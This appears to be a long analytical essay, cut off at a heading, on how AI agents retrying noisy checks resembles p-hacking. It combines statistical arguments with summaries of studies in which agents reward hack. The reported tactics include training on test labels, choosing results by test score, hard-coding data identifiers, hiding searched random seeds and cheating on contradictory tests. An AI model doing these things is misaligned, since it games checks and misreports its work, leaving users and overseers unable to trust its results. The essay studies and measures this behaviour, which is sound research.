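Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect by having models write at least 200 programs for each of a set of short programming exercises. They used the original tests to accept or reject each program, then ran the accepted programs through a much longer set of tests. Some accepted programs were wrong. One was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers. Weaker models'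 accepted programs were wrong more often. If a weak model's accepted programs are wrong too often, no number of attempts lets it match one attempt by a strong model.

The share of accepted programs that were wrong also grew with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to the mix of tasks, since on any one task an accepted program is equally likely to be wrong whether it came first or fiftieth. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to have done so because of a gap in the tests.

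Suppose half of the tasks are easy, and each attempt at them has a 90% chance of producing a correct program and a 1% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. For the other half, those chances are 1% and 5%. The share of accepted programs that are wrong then rises from 6.2% after one attempt to 35.2% after up to 20 attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if computing is free but wrong programs do harm. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models compared. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models had fewer wrong programs accepted, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. The reasoning applies to any model that sometimes satisfies the tests without solving the task.

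Retries can also increase risk when a verifier checks each attempt against a specification. Let g be the probability that an attempt meets the specification but is harmful in a way it doesn't cover. The verifier's limit ε applies only to violations of the specification, so it doesn't limit g. If the agent makes up to n attempts, stopping when the verifier approves one, the chance of ending with a harmful result of this kind can rise from g towards ng. The chance may be higher still if the agent learns from each rejection, because it can then move towards whatever the verifier accepts.

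Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations can fail once a system optimizes for it, so a specification for a strong optimizer may have to be very accurate. They also require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to optimize further. An agent can stop once it passes a pass-or-fail check, but an open-ended score gives it no such stopping point, and each further attempt is another chance to find a gap in the specification.

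### What a certificate has to cover

The same figure of 0.0001 means very different things depending on what it applies to. For an agent that may make up to 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks:

| A risk of at most 0.0001 for each… | Limit for one attempt | Limit for one task | Limit for the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Task | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| Deployment | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

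A certificate that covers a single attempt is enough only if it also states the maximum number of attempts, or a limit on the average number, including attempts by test runners and other agents. For a certificate that covers a whole task or deployment, the world model must include retries. This fits Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, in which the specification applies to a whole policy, which may respond to everything the agent has seen. Both kinds of certificate must state whether harm in discarded attempts counts and which histories they cover.

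Discarded attempts also add to the risk from errors in the world model, because the model could have been wrong at any of their steps, and restoring the sandbox does not undo that. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If an attempt takes 50 steps and ε is 0.0001, the guarantee fails with probability at most 0.5% for one attempt and at most 9.5% for 20 attempts.

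Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If a sandbox can reset in milliseconds, a time limit alone still allows a very large number of attempts, so the approval would also need to expire after a set number of attempts.

Tests can support only fairly weak limits of this kind. Shen and colleagues built a safeguard that restores forgotten safety rules and checks each action before it runs, and they observed no violations with GPT-5.5. Even 515 independent runs without a violation would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of 0.58% per run, which implies a 44% chance of at least one violation over 100 runs. To keep the total risk of a 1,000-attempt deployment below 0.01%, a developer using the union bound would have to keep the risk per attempt at or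 below one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million independent attempts without a failure.

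## How far repeated attempts resemble p-hacking

An agent that can run the noisy check up to 20 times gets a faulty program through with probability 64.2%. A researcher who runs 20 independent tests for effects that don't exist, each at the usual 5% level, has the same chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Statisticians have studied the researcher's problem for decades, and most of what they learned carries over to agents. The main exception is when a reliable check can confirm a result, because that result is right however many attempts it took.

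### How ordinary choices produce false positives

A p-value is the probability, if there is no real effect, of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is at most 0.05, so a single planned test of a nonexistent effect gives a false positive 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) measured how much ordinary flexibility raises that rate. They simulated 15,000 data sets with no real effect, usually with 20 observations in each of two conditions, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

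| What the researcher leaves open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcome measures to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment and reported that students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had listened to another song (p = 0.040). Every statement in the report was true, but the researchers left out that 34 students had taken part instead of 20, that there had been a third song, and that they had tested for significance after roughly every ten participants. They had also collected about a dozen other measures and adjusted for one of them, the father's age. Without that adjustment, p was 0.33.

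Simmons and colleagues did not think such results usually come from dishonesty. When a choice is ambiguous, a researcher who wants a finding will tend to conclude that the option that produces one was right all along.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that multiple comparisons can be a problem even when a researcher runs only one test. In their example, a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to do differently on a maths test depending on whether the questions concern health care or the military. The researcher could explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher tests one comparison and reports it honestly, but different data would have led to a different comparison. A p-value depends on what would have happened with other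 data, so it has to account for those other comparisons.

Selection can also happen between studies. In *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, Robert Rosenthal described an extreme case in which journals publish the 5% of studies that are false positives, while the other 95% stay in file drawers.

### The matching actions of an agent

| Practice in research | Matching action by an agent | What a reader of the result does not see |
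|---|---|---|
| Collecting a new sample after a disappointing one | Rerolling a tool with a new seed | The earlier scores |
| Optional stopping: testing as data arrive and stopping at significance | Rerunning a check until it passes | The number of runs |
| Choosing among outcome measures | Trying several metrics and reporting one | The other metrics |
| Leaving failed studies in a file drawer | Resetting the sandbox after a failure | That the failure happened |
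| Forking paths | Passing first time, but being ready to retry | What the agent would have done after a failure |

These matches are close, but a p-hacker typically varies the analysis of one data set, whereas an agent that retries repeats the same check with new random variation. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, which limits how much a researcher gains from trying several. In the first row of Simmons and colleagues' results, three tests, on two correlated measures and their average, produce a false positive 9.5% of the time. Three independent runs of the noisy check would pass a faulty program at least once 14.3% of the time.

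Results left in a file drawer may be recovered later, unlike attempts erased by a reset. The file drawer problem also shows that selection can occur without any one researcher choosing among their own results. If 20 laboratories each test the same false hypothesis once, on average one will get a significant result and may publish it in good faith. Similarly, if 20 agents each run the noisy check once and a program keeps the first pass, the result has been selected even though no agent's transcript contains a retry. Simmons and colleagues proposed that researchers disclose all their conditions, measures and stopping rules, but acknowledged that this would not reveal unreported experiments.

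Forking paths are harder to apply to an agent's retries. The American Statistical Association stated that valid conclusions require knowing how many analyses the researchers ran, and which. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) objected that this is necessary but not sufficient, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses they would have run on other data. By the same reasoning, an agent that passes on its first run but would have made up to 20 is following a procedure with a 64.2% error rate.

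A complete record is more useful when an agent repeats one fixed check. Suppose the check passes sound programs 95% of the time and faulty ones 5% of the time, and a reviewer starts with even odds that a program is sound. If the runs are independent, each pass multiplies the odds by 19 and each failure divides them by 19. A pass on the first run therefore gives odds of 19 to 1, whatever the agent would have done after a failure. A failure followed by a pass returns the odds to even. If the reviewer knows only that the program passed at least once in 20 runs, the odds are about 1.6 to 1. Gelman's objection still applies when an agent looks at the data before deciding what to test, because the record will show only one test.

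Cost used to limit all these practices. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) points out that recruiting and paying human participants discourages endless variations, while rerunning an experiment on an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies. She lists choices that researchers can exploit, including random seeds and the rules for retrying failed responses, and notes that many of them leave no trace in the published work. To show how much these choices can matter, she tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) also warns that agents make each extra comparison very cheap.

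Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, works less well for studies that use a released model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) explains that researchers can run such a model as often as they like before registering anything. Similarly, an agent could already have run a check before stating that it will run it once.

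### Fresh attempts and repeated looks at the same data

The textbook page *Experimentwise Error Rate* gives the chance of at least one false positive in c independent tests at level α as 1 − (1 − α)ᶜ. The same formula applies to independent runs of the noisy check.

Optional stopping in research usually produces a much lower false-positive rate than the independent formula gives, because each new test includes all the earlier data. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the rates in 1969. The right-hand column gives their results for normally distributed data and equally spaced tests, as Pocock (1978) tabulates them in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*.

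| Number of tests at the 5% level | Independent tests | Repeated looks at accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

*Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of Daniël Lakens's statistics textbook, gives the same error rates for 5, 100 and 1,000 looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a current guideline on reporting medical trials, instead puts the error rate for five looks at about 19%, which is the figure for ten. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) also gives nearly 20% for ten looks.

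The correlation between the test statistics at looks j and k, with j the earlier, is √(j/k). It is 0.71 for the first two looks and 0.97 for the nineteenth and twentieth, so the twentieth look adds very little new chance of a false positive. Repeated testing inflates the false-positive rate even less when each result is simply a win or a loss. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) gives a rate of 10.7% for testing after each of 20 such results, compared with 24.8% for normal data. Part of the reason is that the first five looks cannot produce a false positive, because even five wins out of five have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, above the 0.05 threshold.

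The inflation in the false-positive rate still matters. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition and tests after each new pair, up to 50, and found false positives 22.1% of the time. They also cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop by looking at interim results.

An agent that keeps adding tasks to an evaluation and stops when the average looks good belongs in the column for repeated looks at accumulating data. The independent column applies when an agent reruns a check and reports only the latest run, because it discards the earlier evidence.

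With the noisy check, retries help a faulty program much less if the earlier runs still count. Suppose the agent can stop only when more than half of all its runs so far have passed. A faulty program passes each run with probability 0.05. If it fails the first run, its passes are unlikely ever to outnumber its failures, so the agent's overall chance of meeting the rule is 0.05/0.95, or 5.3%, even with unlimited attempts. Under the original rule, in which one pass is enough, unlimited attempts make success certain.

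### How much luck adds to a score

When runs receive a score instead of a pass or a fail, selection biases the reported score, and the bias is the average amount by which it exceeds the true score. For normally distributed scores, the bias from reporting the best of 20 runs is 1.87 standard deviations, and the upper bound calculated from the KL divergence of best-of-20 is 2.02.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, derived a more general limit. They consider an analyst who could report any of m estimates and chooses one after seeing the data. The mutual information I between the choice and the estimates measures, in nats, how much the choice reveals about their random errors. If extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (the technical condition is "sub-Gaussian"), then

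bias ≤ σ · √(2I).

If the analyst always reports the seventh estimate, the choice carries no information about the errors, so I is zero and there is no bias. If all 20 estimates are equally good and the analyst reports the highest, I is log 20, or 3.00 nats, and the limit on the bias is 2.45 standard deviations.

This limit is looser than 2.02 because it counts all 3.00 nats revealed by the choice of score, and only 2.05 of them describe how unusual the kept score is. Those 2.05 nats are the KL divergence of best-of-20. The other 0.95 nats record that the remaining 19 scores were lower, which has no further effect on the score the agent reports.

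Suppose an agent's true average on a benchmark is 60 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That much noise is realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten runs, which would correspond to standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.9 if the scores were roughly normal.

| Runs | Average bias of the best run (standard deviations) | KL limit | Russo and Zou's limit | Average bias in benchmark points |
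|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.45 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 4.9 |

The best of 20 runs therefore averages 62.8. Suppose a competing agent with a true average of 62 reports a single, equally noisy run. The weaker agent comes out ahead 17% of the time if it also reports one run, but about 68% of the time if it reports its best of 20. Going from 20 runs to 1,000 adds only another 2.1 points, so most of the bias comes from the first few reruns. Using four times as many tasks, with independent luck on each, halves both the standard deviation and the bias.

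Russo and Zou's limit is more useful when the candidates differ or the choice depends only partly on their scores. If an analyst picks at random from the top five of 20 candidates, the mutual information I is log 4, so the limit is 1.67 standard deviations (the actual bias is 1.21). The bias also shrinks when one candidate is better than the others. For two equally good programs, reporting the higher score gives a bias of 0.56 standard deviations. If one program is better by three standard deviations, the agent almost always picks it regardless of noise, and the bias falls to 0.06. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) improves the p-value correction derived from mutual information.

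### Results that stay right

A correct proof is still correct if an agent finds it on the thousandth attempt. Similarly, if an agent retries a download until the file matches its checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents), the user gets a working file. In p-hacking, by contrast, the significant result is only indirect evidence for the claim, and selecting it from many attempts weakens that evidence.

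How closely retrying resembles p-hacking depends on the probability that one attempt produces a wrong result that the check accepts. For a program that checks formal proofs, this probability is close to zero, so the main downside of a thousand attempts is the computing time. For the noisy check and a faulty program, it is 0.05. A check without any noise can be just as bad if it is incomplete. For example, a set of tests might omit decimal numbers, or a formal proof might be valid but prove a slightly different theorem from the one the user wanted.

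Retrying can also recover good work that a noisy check wrongly rejected, a benefit that the p-hacking comparison leaves out. Suppose again that sound programs pass a single run 95% of the time. If 90% of an agent's programs are sound, allowing 20 runs instead of one cuts the share of sound programs rejected from 5% to almost nothing, but raises the share of accepted programs that are faulty from 0.6% to 6.7%. Some users would accept that trade. If only 10% of the programs are sound, the faulty share rises from 32% to 85%, so a pass is very weak evidence that a program is sound. Gelman and Loken make a similar point about research. They expect multiple comparisons to do little harm if real differences are large and measurements are precise.

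A proof that passes a perfect check establishes the theorem even if it took a thousand attempts, but it doesn't show that the agent can usually prove theorems of that kind. If the attempts are independent, a first success after 999 failures suggests a success rate of around 0.1%. The failures don't affect the proof, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent for the next theorem, or estimating what it will cost, needs to know about them.

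### Selection without intent

Gelman and Loken regretted the spread of the term "p-hacking" because it suggests bad faith and because they thought it gave false comfort to researchers who knew they hadn't tried many analyses. The same caution applies to agents. Training on lucky runs can produce a policy that always retries, without anyone aiming to mislead. When a test runner retries automatically, the agent makes no decision to retry.

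Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, reach the same view from statistics. They model a coding agent as a partly random rule that takes a data set and returns an analysis. The random part can include tool outputs that depend on a seed. A p-value that is valid for an analysis fixed in advance may not be valid if the agent chose that analysis after inspecting the data, even if the agent describes the analysis accurately and never searches for a favourable result. When asked for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the four agents they tested reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time.

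Some of these agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but their corrections did not restore valid error rates, because the set of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues see one advantage over human researchers, which is that an agent can be reset and rerun on other samples to measure how strongly its choices depend on the results.

### The falsification-first argument

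Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, think that the success of coding agents has encouraged a false comparison with science. A coding agent can test each candidate program and discard the ones that fail, but an agent that analyses existing data has no such test. Each further analysis adds another plausible explanation, and only new experiments can rule explanations out. They therefore want researchers to treat agents' empirical findings as hypotheses until experiments confirm them, and to publish each claim with the agent's best attempts to refute it. Their practical argument is a good one. Serious attempts at refutation used to take a lot of work, but an agent can now produce them as easily as it produces analyses, so leaving them out is harder to excuse.

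To show how easily agents can produce conflicting findings, Fa and Culjak gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both succeeded, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855.

The two results conflict less than their p-values make it seem. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on a depression scale per unit of vitamin D. The second estimated +0.0005 in the same units, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060, which contains the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was less precise and could not rule out the effect found in the first. Both agents were told to reach a particular result, so the experiment can't measure how often agents select favorable results when nobody asks them to.

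The contrast between software and data analysis is also overstated. Flaky and incomplete tests let wrong programs pass, so an agent that reruns a noisy test is in much the same position as one that reanalyses a data set. In both fields, it is more useful to distinguish cases by the quality of the check.

Attempts to refute a claim also need to be counted. If an agent runs 20 independent tests of a true claim, and each has a 5% chance of contradicting it by accident, the chance that at least one does so is 64.2%. An agent that wants to protect a claim can also run many weak tests and report only those that the claim passed. Fa and Culjak mention POPPER, an agent system that designs a sequence of refutation tests and combines their results in a way that limits how often it accepts a false claim. This does not limit how often a test contradicts a true claim by accident. Fa and Culjak instead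 criticize POPPER for having worked only with existing databases so far.

They expect the difficulty to be temporary, because agents will increasingly run experiments themselves in automated laboratories. New experiments supply evidence that reanalysis cannot. But a laboratory measurement is also a sample from the environment, and an agent that controls the equipment can repeat a disappointing experiment as easily as it can rerun a failing test.

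## What has been observed in AI agents

Researchers have found many cases of AI agents getting scores they did not earn, but they have almost never directly measured rerolling, in which an agent repeats an unchanged step to get a better result. The closest evidence comes from agents that try many solutions and keep the highest-scoring one, in cases where the scores differ partly or entirely by chance. Most other studies concern leaked answers, flawed tests or slanted analyses, which can produce a false result on the first attempt.

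### Predicting coin flips

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a shortcut that raised the score on a public test set but failed on a hidden one. In one task, every row consisted of 50 random numbers and a label decided by a fair coin flip, so no method could predict new labels more than 50% of the time on average. A lasting score above 50% could come only from fitting the particular labels in the public test set, either by reading them or by making many attempts and keeping the best.

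The agents could run a scoring program on the public test set as often as they liked within a time limit. They were told to keep a change if it improved the score and undo it otherwise. The test set had 20, 2,000 or 20,000 rows, and luck alone can raise the score more when there are fewer rows. The best of 20 independent sets of random guesses averages about 71% accuracy on 20 rows, 52.1% on 2,000 and 50.7% on 20,000.

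Two language models judged each finished run, and on average they classed 16.3% of runs on this task as reward hacking. The rates on the other two tasks were 82.5% and 72.5%. Those tasks had a real pattern to find, but they also leaked answers in ways an agent could exploit without luck. In one, the same people or devices appeared in the training data and the public test set, so an agent could look up their earlier values. In the other, the public test rows were near copies of training rows.

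The 16.3% figure is uncertain because one judge flagged 11.7% of the runs and the other flagged 21.0%. It probably also understates the amount of selection. Agents often read the public test labels and used them to compare models, which their instructions forbade. But Prasad and colleagues told the judges not to count this as reward hacking if the submitted program did not contain the leak and scored near chance on the hidden set. No program can predict the hidden labels, so almost all submitted programs meet the second condition.

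The scores are further evidence of selection. If public scores had played no part in choosing a program, it would be as likely to do better on the hidden labels as worse. Among runs that the judges cleared, the program did worse on the hidden labels 69.4% of the time, though the median drop was only half a percentage point, compared with 25 points for the flagged runs. Mild selection on luck therefore seems to have been common even in the cleared runs, as one would expect, since the agents were told to keep whatever raised the score.

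This is selection on chance, but it isn't quite rerolling, because the public labels stay the same and only the agent's predictions vary. It is just as hard to see in the finished work. Both judges flagged the same 41 runs on this task, and in all of them the evidence was in the sequence of attempts, not in the final program's code.

### Keeping whatever improves the score

The instructions in BaitBench follow those of autoresearch, an open-source project that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In autoresearch, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training and checks the result. It keeps the edit if the result has improved. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else. It also has to log every experiment, including the failures.

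This rule can turn noise into apparent progress. Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that make no real difference, and each training run adds random noise to the score. The first edit has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting program's score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. On average, the agent keeps 4.2 useless edits, and the best recorded score is about 2.5 standard deviations better than the program's true average. The log would contain about 96 failed ideas and a few successes, much like the log of a productive research project.

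Notes on autoresearch sessions from that month mention a change of random seed and a change to the warmup (the opening phase of training, when the learning rate rises) whose benefit did not hold up. Changing the seed is one of the clearest forms of rerolling, because a new seed does not make a training method better on average. These notes are the closest to direct evidence of rerolling, but a few edits in one project cannot show how common it is.

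Prasad and colleagues also ran autoresearch themselves with five agents and found no clear cheating. They still found none when they told the agents that the results were for a funding demonstration, or when they set targets that no agent could reach. This is encouraging about deliberate cheating, but it does not rule out selection on noise, because an agent that keeps a lucky edit is following its instructions.

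A seed that an agent found by searching is also hard to recognise. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that it can look like a constant fixed for reproducibility. Their remark comes from an experiment in which they allowed agents to exploit the scoring, so it is not evidence that agents search for seeds unprompted.

In the running example, suppose the result of the noisy check depends entirely on the seed, and the faulty program passes on 5% of seeds. An agent that tries 20 random seeds has a 64.2% chance of finding one that passes, and can then write that seed into the code. Anyone who reruns the code with that seed gets a pass every time and may take this as confirmation that the program works. A reviewer who picks a new seed gets a pass only 5% of the time.

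### Choosing candidates by their test scores

Machine-learning researchers normally divide their data into three parts. They fit models to the training set, choose among them with the validation set, and use the test set once at the end. If test scores influence the choice, the chosen model's test score is no longer a fair estimate of how well it will do on new data.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined whether two open-source automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make this mistake. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write papers. They produce several candidate results and use a language model to decide which to develop or report. To keep the systems from relying on remembered answers, Luo and colleagues invented a task in which the systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects strings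 of coloured shapes.

Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 research projects and ranked them from best to worst. In the original version, the training, validation and test scores gave the same ranking. In the altered version, they inverted only the test scores, so the best candidate had the worst test score. Each system chose among the candidates ten times per project in each version. A system that relied only on training and validation scores would have chosen the same way in both versions.

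| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, inverted | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly responded to the test scores, The AI Scientist v2 more strongly. Choosing candidates this way biases the reported test score upwards, whatever the reason for the choice. One could defend some of the choices, because a candidate with excellent validation scores and a terrible test score looks as if something has gone wrong.

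The experiment shows that luck in the test scores can affect what these systems report, but it does not measure how much luck affects the scores in ordinary use. With 10,000 test examples, as in this task, and an accuracy of about 80%, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Choosing the best of five equally good candidates would add about half a point to the reported accuracy, or less if the candidates make similar mistakes. With only 100 test examples, the same choice could add nearly five points.

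Luo and colleagues also found that both systems sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset, or with data they had generated, and did not always disclose this in their papers. In one experiment, random label errors limited legitimately achievable accuracy to about 80% or 70%, yet four of the 20 runs by The AI Scientist v2 reported 97% or more. Using a new data set is a new draw from the environment, but it would count as an outcome-dependent retry only if the system switched because an earlier result was poor, and nothing shows that it did. Where Agent Laboratory's logs included a reason, it was to make training or prototyping faster.

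### What auditors can see

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of fault: badly chosen benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and selection by test score. For each fault, it judged 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about as good as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

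For selection by test score alone, access to the logs raised the auditor's accuracy from 53.5% to 70%. Its detection rate rose from 32% to 67%, while its false alarm rate barely changed, from 25% to 27%.

Most of this auditor's flags would still be wrong if the fault were uncommon. If one paper in ten had the fault, only about one flag in eight would be correct when the auditor saw the paper alone, and about one in five when it also saw the logs and code. Luo and colleagues had to insert examples of two other faults, leaked data and misused metrics, by hand because the systems produced too few, and hand-made faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Newer models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from 2025. But if a paper describes only the winning candidate, even a better auditor could not tell from the paper alone how many others there were.

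### Many analyses of one data set

Agents that analyse data can also select on chance without drawing new data. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied this with four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short statement of belief on one side of a question and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents took each side of each question.

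On the immigration question, the average estimates from the two sides' agents differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point increase in the immigrant share. Among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same data, the gap between opponents and supporters of immigration was 2.8 points. Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with welfare attitudes, and the gap between the agents shrank to 0.8 points. The remaining gap came from the agents' choices, which turned noise into support for opposite beliefs.

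The logs show that agents on opposite sides got nearly the same results in the first round. They used those results to decide what to try next, and the gap between their results widened with each round, then again when they chose which analysis to report. In one case, two agents found nearly identical negative estimates. The agent assigned an anti-immigration view took its estimate as evidence of harm, while the other attributed its estimate to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

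The final reports gave little sign of this. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports, or 86%. Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, and a majority of reviewers accepted 31. Reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, which could be reasonable on its own, but not the other 99 analyses. A full agent run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The experiment by Miao and colleagues is strong evidence that selection can happen when an agent has a preference and many attempts, but the researchers supplied both. It doesn't show that agents run 100 analyses on their own. It also resembles p-hacking more than rerolling, because the agents varied the analysis and not the data.

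Miao and colleagues propose measuring such selection with the m-value, the probability that an analysis drawn from the range of plausible ones would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported. They estimate it by having agents sample and log many analyses. The m-value is the same idea as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization, with plausible analyses as the reference distribution, so an m-value of 0.05 corresponds to 4.32 bits of optimization. Of the human teams' reported analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5% of the range and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%, compared with about 5% and 1% if the teams had chosen at random. Selection would explain the excess, but it would also arise if human researchers tended to use methods that the agents rarely tried.

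Other work suggests that agents' analyses vary widely even when the agents are not assigned opposing beliefs. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis produced estimates, p-values and conclusions that varied about as much as those of human teams. The language model and the persona both affected the results. About a third of the 1,120 choices and other items the researchers recovered were not on their fixed list of analytical choices to look for, and in at least one case an unlisted choice changed the conclusion.

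Asher, Malzahn and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more directly in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford technical report from February 2026. They ran 640 analysis sessions with the two coding agents, using plain prompts and prompts that asked for a result. According to Miao and colleagues' summary of two recent studies of this kind, explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate their estimates, but ordinary instructions or a hint about the desired direction shifted them only modestly. How well agents resist seems to depend on the wording of the prompt and on how much searching the task involves. Gunsilius and colleagues' agents, for example, usually found significant results in pure noise when asked for a compelling finding.

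### Reward hacking that needs no luck

The most frequent kinds of reward hacking do not depend on chance. Huang and colleagues gave 17 language models one session on each of 38 tasks, without telling them to exploit the scoring. The models exploited it in 30.5% of sessions on research tasks and 2.9% of sessions on narrower tasks that required a specific working program. Common methods included training on the test labels and, when a task let the agent design its own evaluation, designing one that gave a high score. These rates do not measure how often agents reroll. But an agent that runs its own evaluation also has the most freedom to repeat it, so rerolling may also be most likely on research tasks.

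Models differ in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports an experiment with coding tasks that could not be completed honestly because a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradiction in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behavior. However, these tasks could not have revealed rerolling, because an honest program would fail the contradictory test every time.

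An improvement can sometimes be too large for luck to explain. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts to reduce the error of a program that processes recordings of Quran recitation. Claude Code's average error was 0.078, with a standard deviation of 0.011, and Codex's was 0.007. If Claude Code had made 20 attempts and kept the best, its error would have been about 0.058, still far above Codex's. Codex's programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded identifiers from the data, while Claude Code's contained none. Some of those identifiers may have been legitimate, but memorised answers explain the difference much better than lucky runs do.

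### Warnings and reflection

In half of the main BaitBench runs, Prasad and colleagues told agents not to rely on leaks or other shortcuts, and not to keep any improvement that seemed to depend on one. Reward hacking fell from 60.2% to 54.0% across all three tasks. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 percentage points, while four of the seven agents showed no significant change.

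They then required four of the agents to reflect on each experiment when logging it, by labelling it valid, invalid or unsure and giving a reason. The agents were not allowed to keep an experiment they had labelled invalid. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents reward hacked in 56.3% with this requirement (40 of 71 runs) and 55.6% without it (35 of 63). There was no sign that reflection helped, but the samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

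Before BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues asked an agent to log its experiments while it trained a language model, and cheating fell from two of three runs to none of three. With so few runs, the difference could easily have been chance. In BaitBench, every agent had instructions to keep a log, but more than half of the runs still involved reward hacking.

The agents often knew that their methods were questionable. In 59.3% of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent identified the shortcut in writing or questioned whether the method was valid. The rule against shortcuts changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In cases where an agent exploited a shortcut both with and without the rule, it openly questioned the method 9.7% of the time without the rule and 26.5% of the time with it.

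### Counter-evidence and a direct test

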